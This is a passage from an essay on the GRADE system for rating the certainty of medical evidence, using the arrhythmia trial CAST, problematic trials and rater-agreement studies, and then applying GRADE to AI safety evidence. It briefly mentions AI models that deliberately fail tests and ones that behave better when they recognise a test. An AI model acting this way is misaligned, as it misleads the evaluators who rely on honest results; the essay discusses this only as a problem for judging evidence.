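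The comparison treatment can go out of date as well. Guyatt and colleagues cite an analysis of 49 US trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Seven began enrolling patients in a control group after another trial had shown that a different treatment delayed the disease for longer than the control treatment. The drug industry was the main funder of all seven. These trials can show that a new drug is better than an inferior treatment, but they provide only indirect evidence of how it compares with the best one.

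### A surrogate outcome that failed

In the 1980s, doctors worried about extra heartbeats after a heart attack because patients who had them were more likely to die suddenly. A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and electrical system, so that it sometimes beats before it has filled with blood. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these extra beats can develop into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that can kill within minutes. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed likely that they would save lives.

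The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption. Veeva's trial database entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, describes a double-blind study that began enrolling patients at 27 centres in June 1987 and planned to include 4,400. The patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none.

The researchers first gave each patient one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) to see whether any of them suppressed the patient's extra heartbeats. Of the 2,309 patients who had started this phase by March 1989, 1,727 had their extra beats suppressed and went on to the main trial. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to the active drug or a placebo.

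The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months of follow-up.

| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |
| Death from arrhythmia or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |

The researchers stopped giving patients the two drugs. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991).

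Every patient in the main trial had already responded to a drug, so a failure to suppress the extra beats could not explain why more than twice as many patients died on the drugs.

The researchers continued testing the third drug, moricizine, in a second phase and tried to enrol patients at higher risk, who had more to gain. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), they stopped this phase early too, because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug and there was little chance of showing a long-term benefit.

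### How GRADE handles surrogates

Extra heartbeats were a surrogate outcome, measured in place of deaths. GRADE reviewers who have only surrogate data first name the outcome that patients care about, then rate how much they can learn about it from the surrogate. In the heart valve review that ended at very low certainty, patients wanted to know whether their symptoms would return over the long term, but the trials had measured the area of the valve opening after 30 months. The reviewers listed "symptoms" as the outcome and lowered the rating partly because they had to infer symptoms from the valve area.

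Reviewers lower the rating by one or two levels, depending on how likely they think a change in the surrogate is to lead to a change in the real outcome. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of kidney failure, which disturbs the body's calcium and phosphate and can lead to broken bones and heart attacks. If a trial measured only calcium and phosphate, reviewers would lower the rating by two levels. If it measured bone density as a surrogate for fractures, or calcium deposits in the heart's arteries as a surrogate for heart attacks, they might lower it by only one, because these are closer to the harm itself.

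GRADE did not exist in the 1980s, but we can work out roughly how a reviewer using it would have rated the evidence for the arrhythmia drugs. If several large, consistent randomised trials had shown that the drugs suppressed extra beats, the reviewer would have rated the evidence about extra beats as high certainty. The reviewer would probably have rated the same trials two levels lower, as low certainty, for evidence about deaths, and would have written, in GRADE's standard wording, that the drugs "may reduce deaths".

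Saying that the drugs "may reduce deaths" would have been better than assuming that they worked, but it is a mild description of drugs that more than doubled deaths. The rating shows readers how unsure to be, but not that the treatment might do the opposite of what they hope. A panel would have had to think of that possibility itself and ask for a trial that counted deaths.

Reviewers could try to be more exact by assuming a numerical relationship between the surrogate and the real outcome and modelling the results. Guyatt and colleagues leave this out of Core GRADE because they expect it to add little rigour. CAST gives some support to that view. A model built on the accepted theory would have predicted fewer deaths from the reduction in extra beats, and its precision would have made that wrong prediction look more convincing.

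### Applying the new finding too widely

A finding that undermines old evidence also answers a specific question, and people can apply it too broadly. The CAST researchers advised against encainide and flecainide only for patients like those in the trial, and said it was unknown whether the results applied to others who might take drugs for an abnormal heart rhythm.

*Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* describes how guideline writers extended the warning to every drug in flecainide's class, including propafenone, which CAST had not tested. They also extended it, without relevant data, to all forms of structural heart disease, such as thickened heart muscle. CAST's patients had all had heart attacks, and few had had treatment to restore blood flow to the heart (about 19% had had a procedure to open a blocked artery, and another 19% bypass surgery).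 *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts that the warning was justified for patients with a previous heart attack and a weak heart, but calls extending it to such different conditions a major error of interpretation.

In GRADE's terms, CAST is direct evidence about patients like those it enrolled and indirect evidence about everyone else, so certainty that flecainide is dangerous should be lower for someone with thickened heart muscle and no history of heart attacks. Lower certainty doesn't make the drug safe for them. After a trial in which so many people died, doctors could sensibly avoid the drug in similar patients until someone tested it, but avoiding it made it harder to learn whether it harmed them. According to *Reappraising Use of Flecainide*, researchers excluded patients with structural heart disease from later trials because of CAST, and the advice not to give them flecainide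 was shaped more by this exclusion than by any harm seen in large studies.

### Trials that may not be real

In all these cases, researchers had measured something real. It was not clear that they had in an Egyptian trial of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, as a treatment for covid-19. The researchers had posted their paper on Research Square, a website for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. The site withdrew it on 14 July 2021 because of evidence of plagiarism and anomalies in the data.

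By then, reviewers had already pooled the trial with others. *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022) reports that ivermectin appeared to cut the risk of death by 92% in the suspect trial (relative risk 0.08, 95% interval 0.02 to 0.35). In the studies at low risk of bias, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 44% reduction to a 66% increase.

One Italian team submitted its ivermectin review without knowing that the Egyptian trial had been withdrawn a month earlier. Its original analysis had suggested that ivermectin reduced deaths among severely ill patients, but this apparent benefit disappeared when the team removed the trial (Cruciani, Pati and colleagues, 2021, *Correction*). The certainty rating did not change. The team had already judged the evidence to be of low or very low certainty, partly because most of the studies, including the Egyptian one, were at risk of bias.

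GRADE therefore gave readers of the review some protection, since they already knew not to rely on its results. But a false result stayed in the analysis until the reviewers removed the trial.

Cochrane excludes suspect studies from its reviews rather than relying on the certainty rating to account for them. Its policy is to list retracted trials as excluded studies, whatever the reason for the retraction, because the published notice may not include every reason. It also tells reviewers to leave out "problematic studies", which it defines as those with serious questions about the trustworthiness of the data or findings. A study can be problematic without having been retracted, and retraction can take years.

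Reviewers then need a way to spot problematic studies themselves. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool with 21 checks for randomised trials. Reviewers look for retractions and other warnings, signs that the trial could not have happened as described (such as implausibly fast recruitment), copied text or images, and impossible results. Some checks need only arithmetic. For instance, ten patients' whole-number pain scores cannot average 3.47.

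The reviewers then decide whether they have no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns about the trial. No fixed number of failed checks determines the level of concern. If their concerns are serious, they exclude the trial. If they have some concerns, they run the analysis with and without it to see whether the result changes. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend making these checks before assessing risk of bias, so that reviewers don't spend time judging the methods of a trial that may never have taken place.

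Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that 26% of the trials submitted to one anaesthesia journal were problematic, and a study that found 847 systematic reviews containing at least one retracted trial. Removing the retracted trials changed the size of the effect in 16% of the meta-analyses and reversed its direction in about 8%.

### Where the line falls

Lowering a rating only makes sense if the data came from real patients. Reviewers can then ask how those patients differed from the target population, or which way a bias would have pushed the result. Reviewers can't answer either question if the data were invented.

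Lowering the certainty rating also leaves the estimate unchanged. Suppose that in a group of genuine trials, 50 of 500 patients die with a drug and 50 of 500 die without it, while a fabricated trial reports 4 deaths among 200 patients with the drug and 40 among 200 without it. Together, the trials show 54 deaths among 700 patients with the drug and 90 among 700 without it, a 40% reduction. Even if a reviewer lowers the certainty from moderate to low or very low, the summary table will still show a large benefit, all of it from the fabricated trial, until that trial is removed.

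Wilkinson and colleagues stress that their tool is not a test for fraud, since an honest mistake can also ruin a trial. If a pharmacist had accidentally swapped the drug and the placebo for an unknown number of patients, the results would be as useless to reviewers as if someone had made them up.

Leaving out studies of an obsolete glucose monitor is different from leaving out a trial because its data are untrustworthy. The monitor studies are still good evidence about the old monitor, and another review could use them, whereas the untrustworthy trial is not reliable evidence on any question.

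By this standard, the hacking test with the software crashes counts as flawed evidence, because the results from the tasks unaffected by the crashes are real. If the developer had made up the scores, reviewers should throw the test out. A model that deliberately fails a test is a harder case, because the scores are real but may provide little evidence of what it can do.

Excluding too much is also a risk. *Trustworthiness assessment as an inclusion criterion* reports that when researchers applied an earlier screening tool to 375 trials in 18 Cochrane reviews, they removed 95 trials, and the main results table changed in 13 of the reviews. The tool set aside any trial that failed even one of four questions, so some of those trials may have been sound. The researchers classed the ones that had not been retracted as "awaiting classification", which let them return if someone resolved the doubts.

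Removing a trial can also change the certainty rating of the remaining evidence. The other trials may agree better without it, which would remove a reason to lower the rating, or they may include too few patients, which would be a new reason to lower it. Cochrane therefore requires authors to redo the analysis in a full update of the review, and it adds a note to warn readers until then.

In the worst cases, Cochrane may retract the review itself. It decides case by case, and its advisers could not agree on when a review should be retracted. Some thought it would be enough if 15% of the data came from a retracted trial, others wanted more than 50%, and some thought a review should rarely be retracted for this reason alone.

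## Do raters agree, and do the ratings predict which findings last?

Most steps in GRADE depend on judgement, so two careful reviewers can rate the same trials differently. Even when they agree, their rating may be a poor guide to whether the result will last. Researchers have found that trained raters agree moderately well and that results rated high usually last. There is much less evidence that results rated moderate, low and very low differ from one another in how often they last.

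### How far raters agree

Two raters will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers use statistics that correct for it. One of these, kappa, is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Suppose two raters each call the evidence imprecise in 80% of cases. They would agree 68% of the time by chance, so if they agree 84% of the time, kappa is only 0.5.

In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) applied GRADE to three of their research centre's reviews, which covered drugs for bronchiolitis (a chest infection in infants), treatments for torn shoulder tendons, and pain relief after a hip fracture. For each review, two experienced reviewers independently rated the evidence.

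| What they judged | Bronchiolitis (51 assessments) | Shoulder tendons (24) | Hip fracture (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Inconsistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Indirectness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Imprecision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall rating | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

The decimals are kappas. The percentages show how often the two reviewers agreed, without a correction for chance. Hartling and colleagues used percentages where one reviewer had given the same answer every time, because kappa can't be calculated in that case.

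The reviewers agreed most about inconsistency, mainly because they relied on I², a measure of variation between studies. They generally called results inconsistent if I² was above 50% and consistent if it was below 20%. But raters who share a rule of thumb can agree and still be wrong. In the trials of knee injections, for example, two raters using this rule would both have found inconsistency, even though nearly all the trials favoured the injections.

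Raters had the most trouble judging imprecision. Some comparisons had no pooled result, so there was no single confidence interval to check against a threshold. For others, nobody had established how large a difference would matter to patients. Hartling and colleagues concluded that reviewers need to set a threshold for each outcome in advance, and Core GRADE now includes this step.

Other disagreements came from gaps in the instructions, which clearer guidance could fix. The reviewers weren't sure how to turn a cohort study's quality score, which ran from 0 to 9, into one of three categories for risk of bias. Some also thought that a single study was enough for a rating of "low", and that "very low" should mean there was no evidence.

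Sources disagree about which of GRADE's criteria is the least reliable. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, which summarises several studies of agreement, describes imprecision and risk of bias as the criteria that raters apply most consistently, and indirectness as the one that needs the most judgement. Hartling and colleagues found nearly the reverse, perhaps partly because they used a narrow version of indirectness, which covered surrogate outcomes and indirect comparisons but not differences between the patients studied and the patients of interest.

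Agreement was higher in a larger study, *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015), in which 13 professional reviewers rated 160 bodies of evidence, with two reviewers for each. They used the version of GRADE developed for the Evidence-based Practice Centers, which write systematic reviews for the US government. Agreement on the overall rating was 0.56 (95% interval 0.40 to 0.68), on a scale that works much like kappa. Six of the 13 reviewers had used GRADE on five reviews or fewer, which may have reduced agreement. But both reviewers received the same prepared summary, which included risk of bias ratings for each trial, and they would probably have agreed less if they had assessed the trials themselves.

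The most favourable figures come from Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), a group that included several of GRADE's developers. They recruited 10 students of health research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group. After two training exercises, each person rated the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by general impression and then using GRADE.

| Raters | General impression (95% interval) | Using GRADE (95% interval) |
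|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.31 (0.21 to 0.42) | 0.66 (0.56 to 0.75) |
| GRADE Working Group members | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.37) | 0.72 (0.61 to 0.79) |

When both groups relied on general impressions, Working Group members agreed with one another no better than students did, so expertise alone did little to improve agreement. Reliability more than doubled in both groups when they used GRADE. Some of the gain may have come from looking at the evidence a second time, since everyone recorded a first impression before using GRADE.

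Reliability rose to between 0.74 and 0.80 with three raters and between 0.79 and 0.84 with four. This suggests that the figures measure the reliability of the average of several people's ratings, which is higher than that of one person's. If so, the standard formula gives agreement between two individuals of about 0.49 for the students and 0.56 for the Working Group members, close to what Gartlehner and colleagues found. Asking pairs of raters to agree on a joint rating did not improve reliability. An organisation that wants more reliable ratings may therefore do better to collect more independent ratings than to hold longer discussions.

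### Checking ratings against later trials

GRADE originally defined evidence as high quality if further research was very unlikely to change people's confidence in the estimate (Mercuri and Baigrie, 2018, *What confidence should we have in GRADE?*). That definition includes a forecast, which researchers can test by rating the evidence available at one date and checking whether later trials change the result.

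Gartlehner and colleagues did this with old trials. They took 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane authors had rated high, each with more than eight randomised trials, and pooled only the earlier trials in each. From a set of ten, for instance, they might pool the first four, then the first six. This produced the 160 bodies of evidence that their reviewers rated without knowing the results of the full sets.

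The researchers treated the result from the full set as the right answer. They called an early estimate stable if it was similar in size to the final one and its statistical significance had not changed. They repeated the analysis with three definitions of "similar". To find out what people thought the ratings meant, they used a survey of 208 experts who produce or use systematic reviews.

The experts expected at least 86% of high-rated estimates to remain stable, but 71% or 76% did, depending on the definition of stability. They expected no more than 33% of very low-rated estimates to remain stable, but 54% did even on the strictest definition. Only the results for moderate ratings matched expectations on all three definitions.

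The shortfall among high ratings is less alarming than it looks, because the reviewers gave only 17 of the 160 bodies of evidence that rating. If two or three more of those estimates had lasted, the result would have met the experts' expectations. The figure for very low ratings comes from only 24 bodies of evidence and has an interval from 33% to 74%.

The researchers also used a concordance index to see whether the ratings separated the estimates that lasted from those that didn't. They paired every stable estimate with every unstable one and scored each pair 1 if the stable estimate had the higher rating, 0 if the unstable one did, and 0.5 if the ratings were equal. The index is the average of these scores. It would be 1 if every stable estimate were rated above every unstable one, and about 0.5 if ratings were assigned at random.

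Gartlehner and colleagues got indexes of 0.57, 0.56 and 0.58 for the three definitions. Given how often the reviewers used each level, about a third of the pairs would have been ties. An index of 0.57 then means roughly that the stable estimate had the higher rating in 41% of pairs and the lower rating in 27%. The ratings contain some information, but using them to guess which of two findings would last would often give the wrong answer. The confidence intervals run from about 0.5 to 0.67, so the ratings' predictive accuracy is modest even at the upper end.

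The study's design may have been unfair to GRADE. It included only bodies of evidence that eventually earned a high rating, which excluded treatments whose trials continued to conflict or turned out to be badly biased. A low rating would have been a useful warning in those cases, so leaving them out probably made low ratings look too pessimistic. But the design also helped GRADE by including the early trials in the final result, so an estimate based on eight of ten trials could not change much. Two of the researchers belonged to the GRADE Working Group, so hostility to the system probably doesn't explain the poor result.

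### What happened when Cochrane updated its reviews

*High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence* (Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) compared the ratings in 207 pairs of original Cochrane reviews and their updates with new trials. The odds that a rating changed were 2.1 times as high for evidence first rated low or very low as for evidence first rated moderate or high (95% interval 1.19 to 4.12). Of 39 reviews that started at very low, nine rose to moderate or high, while none that started at moderate or high fell to very low.

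This supports GRADE less than it seems to, because the change was in the ratings. New trials add patients, which can remove imprecision as a reason for rating evidence down. Many low ratings would therefore rise over time even if low-rated results were no more likely than others to be wrong.

The researchers also checked whether the estimates had changed, using 192 pairs of reviews. They divided the odds ratio from one version of a review by the odds ratio from the other, so 1 meant no change. The average was 1.02 both for reviews whose rating rose from low or very low to moderate or high and for reviews whose rating made the opposite change. They concluded that current methods of appraising evidence urgently need refinement.

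That conclusion goes further than their data. Only 16 reviews had moved down, and the interval for that group ran from 0.44 to 2.37, so it is compatible with a very large change in either direction. Averages can also hide changes, because estimates that grow and estimates that shrink cancel out. In addition, 71 of the updates had added only one trial, although the researchers found the same pattern in the updates that added more.

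*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues, 2024) looked more directly at whether results lasted. It counted how many of 150 Cochrane reviews of randomised trials kept both the direction of the effect and its statistical significance after an update.

| Original rating | Reviews | Same direction and significance after the update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
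| Moderate | 45 | 75.6% |
| Low | 48 | 64.6% |
| Very low | 28 | 75.0% |

Estimates rated high certainty changed the least, typically by a factor of 1.06, compared with 1.12 to 1.33 at the other levels. Below high, a lower rating did not reliably mean a less stable result, and results rated very low lasted about as often as those rated moderate. The paper's full title says that evidence of moderate or lower certainty "may be equally prone to being unstable". The "may" is warranted because the study was too small to detect a modest difference between these levels, so it can't show that they are the same. With 45 moderate and 48 low reviews, the long-run share of results that last could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 86% for moderate evidence and 50% to 77% for low.

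### Do the middle ratings mean anything?

GRADE can express partial confidence only if its middle ratings distinguish findings that are more likely to last from those that are less likely to. If only "high" differs from the rest, GRADE is closer to a pass mark than a four-level scale. In that case, if the hacking test's rating were lowered from moderate to low, readers would still learn what had gone wrong with the test, but they would have no basis for treating the developer's conclusion as much more likely to be wrong.

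Two other results suggest that the middle levels do carry some information. Djulbegovic and colleagues found a steady decline when they grouped the same reviews by how many kinds of limitation the evidence had, instead of by final rating.

| Number of limitations | Same direction and significance after the update |
|---|---|
| None | 93.2% |
| One | 74.5% |
| Two | 68.2% |
| Three | 61.5% |

The largest drop still comes with the first limitation. Each further limitation brings a drop of six or seven percentage points, which is small enough that it could be due to chance in a study of this size. If the pattern is real, though, readers may learn more from the list of reasons than from the final label.

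Some of the same researchers then tried a different measure in a conference abstract, *What is the probability that higher vs lower quality of evidence represents "true" effects* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues). They counted the estimates that stayed within 10% of their original value. The proportion fell by about 20 percentage points with each step down in rating (95% interval 15 to 26), as it should on a four-level scale. The pattern was less clear with a 5% margin, although high certainty estimates still stayed within it more often than the rest (53% compared with 25%).

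So the same 150 pairs of reviews support different conclusions depending on how you define a lasting result. A 10% margin is strict, and estimates based on few patients will often fall outside it simply because they are imprecise. The steady decline may therefore show mostly that GRADE is good at detecting imprecision. That is useful, but a confidence interval already gives readers much of the same information.

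### Is stability a fair test?

All these studies treat a lasting result as a sign that the original evidence was good. That was reasonable under GRADE's early definitions, which referred to further research, but GRADE's developers later dropped that wording because often nobody does any further research. The current definition depends on a threshold or range, so a closer test would check whether the later estimate stayed on the same side of the threshold, or within the same range, as the original reviewers had judged. The studies above instead used statistical significance, direction and size.

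The choice of measure can make weak evidence look better than it is. Suppose a few small trials suggest that a drug reduces deaths by 20%, with a confidence interval from a 60% reduction to a 60% increase. An update then finds a 10% reduction, with an interval from a 40% reduction to a 35% increase. The evidence counts as stable because the direction is the same and neither result is statistically significant, but neither version established that the drug works. In all, 75% of very low certainty results lasted, and some of those may have been of this kind.

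Stability also depends on how much new evidence arrives. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes*, a study of Cochrane reviews on pregnancy and childbirth, found that estimates changed most in the reviews that had gained the highest percentage of new trials and participants. A new trial of 500 patients can hardly move the average of a review that already covers 20,000, but it could greatly change the average of a review that covers 300. High certainty evidence usually comes from many patients, so its estimates are stable partly because new trials add relatively little data. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing the original estimate with the results of the new trials alone.

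The most serious difficulty is that an estimate can be stable and wrong. If patients in every trial of a painkiller know whether they are taking it, each new trial is likely to exaggerate the benefit in the same way, and the pooled result will hardly change. Indirectness is even harder to detect. Before CAST, researchers could have run many more trials testing whether the arrhythmia drugs suppressed extra heartbeats. The results would probably have agreed, and nobody would have learned that the drugs killed people. Reviewers who rated that evidence down for using a surrogate outcome would have been right, but their rating would have looked wrong under a test of stability.

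A different kind of study often overturns earlier evidence. Djulbegovic and colleagues give the example of hormone replacement therapy, which observational studies had linked to a 40% to 50% reduction in heart attacks before randomised trials pointed to harm. Randomised trials also overturned observational studies of high-dose chemotherapy with stem cell transplants for breast cancer, which had suggested that about 50% more women survived free of disease than in the past. GRADE starts observational evidence at low because of cases like these. Cochrane updates rarely test this rule, because they mostly add randomised trials to randomised trials. Djulbegovic and colleagues acknowledge that GRADE may be better at separating randomised from observational evidence than at ranking one set of trials against another.

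### The arithmetic of levels

GRADE ranks certainty in levels but doesn't measure the distance between them. The gap between high and moderate may not be the same size as the gap between low and very low, yet reviewers add and subtract levels as if they were numbers.

Mercuri and Baigrie argue that any change in confidence needs a theoretical or empirical justification. They compare GRADE with Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for updating a belief when new evidence arrives:

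P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis, such as "this drug prevents strokes", and E is the evidence. P(H) is how probable the hypothesis seemed before seeing the evidence, and P(H|E) is how probable it should seem after. P(E|H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the probability of seeing it whether or not the hypothesis is true. Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if the hypothesis is false.

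A fixed deduction causes problems, as an invented example shows. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 50% chance that a drug works, and a trial then produces a result that is nine times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. The panel should now be 90% sure that it works. If the panel then learns that the assessors knew who had taken the drug, the right correction depends on what they were assessing. For deaths, the result might still be eight times as likely if the drug works, and the panel should be 89% sure. For pain scores, knowing who took the drug could explain almost the whole difference, so the result might be only 1.2 times as likely if the drug works, and the panel should be 55% sure. A reviewer using GRADE has to express each of these corrections as zero, one or two levels.

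Mercuri and Baigrie also object to the starting levels. They imagine a single well-run trial with 2,000 participants in which a blood thinner reduces strokes by 20%. GRADE would class this as high-quality evidence. But many clinical results don't hold up when other researchers repeat the work, and someone who knew that might reasonably be less sure.

Djulbegovic and colleagues make a related complaint, that GRADE adds up flaws that may bias an estimate in opposite directions. If one flaw exaggerates a benefit and another hides part of it, the estimate could be about right, yet reviewers may lower the rating twice. Core GRADE partly addresses this by having reviewers consider the direction of a bias, as they did for the malaria trials of primaquine.

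Mercuri and Baigrie quote GRADE's developers as saying that "the assessment of evidence quality is a subjective process", and that GRADE does not remove the need for judgement. According to the GRADE Working Group, a systematic and explicit approach helps to prevent errors, lets other people criticise the judgements, and makes them easier to communicate. On this view, the levels summarise reasons that readers can inspect and dispute, and are not measurements.

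The study by Mustafa and colleagues supports part of this defence, since people who followed the procedure agreed much more than people who relied on their impressions. A Bayesian panel would also need numbers that are hard to get. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite research in which inadequate or unclear randomisation exaggerated treatment effects by 11% on average, and missing or unclear double-blinding by 13%. But other research has not always found such effects, and an average across hundreds of trials may be far from the exaggeration in any one trial. Panels that had to estimate these numbers would still be making judgements, and the decimal places might make those judgements look more objective than they are.

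However, people treat the ratings as more than shorthand. The experts surveyed for Gartlehner and colleagues' study attached definite forecasts to them. If GRADE's developers intend the labels as forecasts, the labels need to match what happens, and writing down the reasons for a rating doesn't ensure that. Otherwise, many users have misunderstood the labels.

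## What would GRADE's criteria mean for evidence about an AI system?

GRADE's five reasons for rating down apply fairly easily to AI, since a study of an AI model can also be biased, too small, or about a different question from the one the decision-maker needs answered. The starting level is harder to adapt, because AI researchers have no agreed ranking of study designs. Anyone who borrows the system also has to restate the target question, which medicine frames around patients and treatments.

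### Restating the target question

In AI, the population becomes a particular version of a model in its deployment setting, which includes who can use the model and what tools it has. The intervention is a safety measure, such as a monitor that blocks dangerous answers, or the access a developer plans to grant. The comparison could be the same model without the safety measure, or people who have only a search engine. The outcome is the harm that matters to the decision-maker.

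For the invented hacking test, the full question might be how many more criminals would break into a company's network if they could use this version of the model for a month, with the developer's safeguards switched on, than if they had only their existing tools. Reviewers can see before they look at the score that the test involved no criminals and no comparison.

Raters need to take special care over which version of a model was tested. A drug's molecule stays the same for decades, but developers may replace a model within months. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports large gains when researchers repeated tests on later models. On one set of 70 scientific tasks, an older model's score was a poor predictor of a newer one's.

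Some rating schemes let results expire when the system changes. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel et al., 2026) proposes a scale for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. A level on this scale applies only to the release that the assessors examined and lapses when the developer publishes another. GRADE reviewers would instead keep the old result as indirect evidence and lower its rating according to how much the change is likely to matter. Expiry stops people from citing outdated results, but it treats a small correction the same as a completely new model.

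### Translating the reasons for rating down

| Reason for rating down | Counterpart in AI evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Faults in the test push the score up or down | The model saw the test questions during training, or its tools crashed |
| Inconsistency | Results differ between models, prompts or laboratories, and nobody can explain why | A safety measure halves harmful answers in one model and does nothing in a similar one |
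| Indirectness | The model, users, tasks or outcome differ from those in the target question | A chemistry quiz stands in for laboratory work |
| Imprecision | There are too few tasks, runs or participants to tell on which side of the threshold the effect lies | A model fails none of 50 tests, which is compatible with a failure rate of about 6% |
| Publication bias | Developers or researchers hold back unfavourable results | A company publishes three tests that its model passed and omits a fourth that it failed |

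Some flaws fit under more than one heading. For example, if a model recognises a test and behaves better than usual, the evidence could count as either biased or indirect. Reviewers should choose one heading and lower the rating only once, as they would in medicine.

Imprecision is easy to underestimate because rerunning a model takes little effort. If testers run 50 hacking tasks 20 times each, they have 1,000 results and a good idea of how the model does on those 50 tasks. They still know little about how it would do on other tasks, because they have sampled only 50.

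Researchers often leave out information that reviewers would need. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,289 studies of systems that save computing power by choosing which model, or which part of a model, handles each input. Only 25% of the studies that compared methods reported repeated runs or any measure of variation in their main comparisons. Of the studies built on pretrained language models, 95% did not address whether the test questions might have been in the training data.

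Publication bias is probably the hardest criterion to apply. The FDA's records exposed the missing antidepressant trials, but a developer that tests its own model may be the only one who knows which tests were run. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal aimed at a leading machine-learning conference, lists what developers usually fail to disclose. For example, a developer that reports a low risk to critical infrastructure typically describes its method vaguely, uses its own testers and gives outsiders no access.

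Funnel plots rarely help detect publication bias in AI research because the studies measure too many different things to put their effects on one scale. Mai and colleagues instead compared studies from journals and conferences with preprints, which researchers post without peer review. Of the studies with a named journal or conference, 78.8% reported better quality than their baseline, compared with 73.5% of the preprints. The gap is small, but it is what we would expect if journals and conferences favored positive results.

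The reasons for rating up will rarely apply, because they require evidence with no other serious weakness and most AI safety evidence is at least somewhat indirect. Even a very large effect doesn't make the evidence more direct.

### The starting level

Researchers who experiment on AI models can usually avoid the confounding that leads GRADE to start non-randomised studies at low certainty. They can give the same model the same 100 requests with and without a safety measure and change nothing else, whereas no patient can both take a drug and not take it over the same month. By GRADE's reasoning, such an experiment should start at high certainty even without randomisation.

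But the high starting level applies only to a narrow claim. In the invented safety training example, the developer could be very sure that the training changed the model's answers to those 100 requests, and much less sure that the model would refuse when members of the public asked. The main weakness is now indirectness rather than bias. Researchers in many fields call this the difference between internal validity (whether a result is right for the thing studied) and external validity (whether it holds elsewhere). *The Gold in Bias* (2026), a catalogue of biases in AI systems, lists the two as separate sources of evidence. GRADE's starting level addresses only a threat to internal validity.

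Much of the evidence about AI systems doesn't come from controlled experiments. If one company's chatbot gives fewer dangerous answers than another's, the cause could be its safety training, its size, its data or the instructions the company adds to each conversation. A comparison like this has the same problem as the breakfast cereal studies, so as evidence about the effect of safety training it should also start at low certainty. Records of accidents and misuse are also observational, although they may be the most direct evidence available.

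Starting all AI evidence at low because laboratory tests often fail to predict real use would count one flaw twice, since reviewers would later lower the rating again for indirectness. It would also underrate experiments that are well controlled and direct. For example, a developer might randomly assign half of its real users to a version with a new monitor and count the dangerous answers that each group receives. That experiment should start with a higher rating than a set of quiz questions given to the model.

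It is probably better to start controlled experiments at high certainty for the effect they measured, and ask reviewers to justify each step from that effect to the target question. But if most laboratory results lose two levels for indirectness, they will end up at low or very low, and a four-level scale will leave little room to distinguish a good laboratory test from a bad one.

Reporting directness separately is one way around the shortage of levels. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict the consequences of actions, gives each result a code from E1 to E4 for how directly it bears on such systems. Other codes record what kind of outcome the researchers measured and whether the work has been published. Two results from the same paper can have different codes.

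### A precedent in mathematical models

GRADE's developers have already extended the system beyond trials in patients to areas such as diagnostic tests and animal studies. The closest precedent for a long chain of inference is their guidance on mathematical models, such as those that forecast how a disease will spread. *GRADE Guidelines 30* (Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues) reports the conclusions of experts in modelling and health who held a workshop in 2017. They agreed that all of GRADE's criteria apply to a model's results, although the details would differ between fields.

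Reviewers first describe an ideal model for the question, with the right population, interventions and outcomes, and then compare the available models with it. Otherwise, the available data could determine what the model looks like. A reviewer of AI evidence could likewise describe the ideal hacking test before looking at existing tests. Nobody could ethically run a trial that gives real criminals a month with the AI model, but describing that trial would show how far each available test falls short.

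Brozek and colleagues also ask reviewers to check for indirectness in the data that go into a model, which may not suit the model, and in its results, which may not suit the decision. Suppose a developer estimates how much harm its chatbot will do by multiplying the number of people who ask for dangerous instructions each month by the share of requests the chatbot grants and the share of those answers that a monitor fails to block. If the share of requests granted comes from last year's chatbot, that input is indirect. The result is also indirect if the decision-maker cares about injuries, because the developer has only estimated the number of dangerous answers.

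Their most useful rule for AI may be that the certainty of a model's inputs, taken together, can be no higher than that of the least certain input to which the results are sensitive. In the chatbot example, the developer may know from its records exactly how many people ask for dangerous instructions, but have tested the monitor on only 20 answers. If the monitor's failure rate has a low certainty rating, and plausible values for it would change the estimate a great deal, the inputs together can be rated no higher than low, however good the records are.

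The guidance also warns reviewers not to count one model as several when different teams have used it with different inputs. The same mistake is easy to make with AI evidence. Ten chatbots from ten companies may all run on one underlying model, in which case tests of them are less independent than they look.

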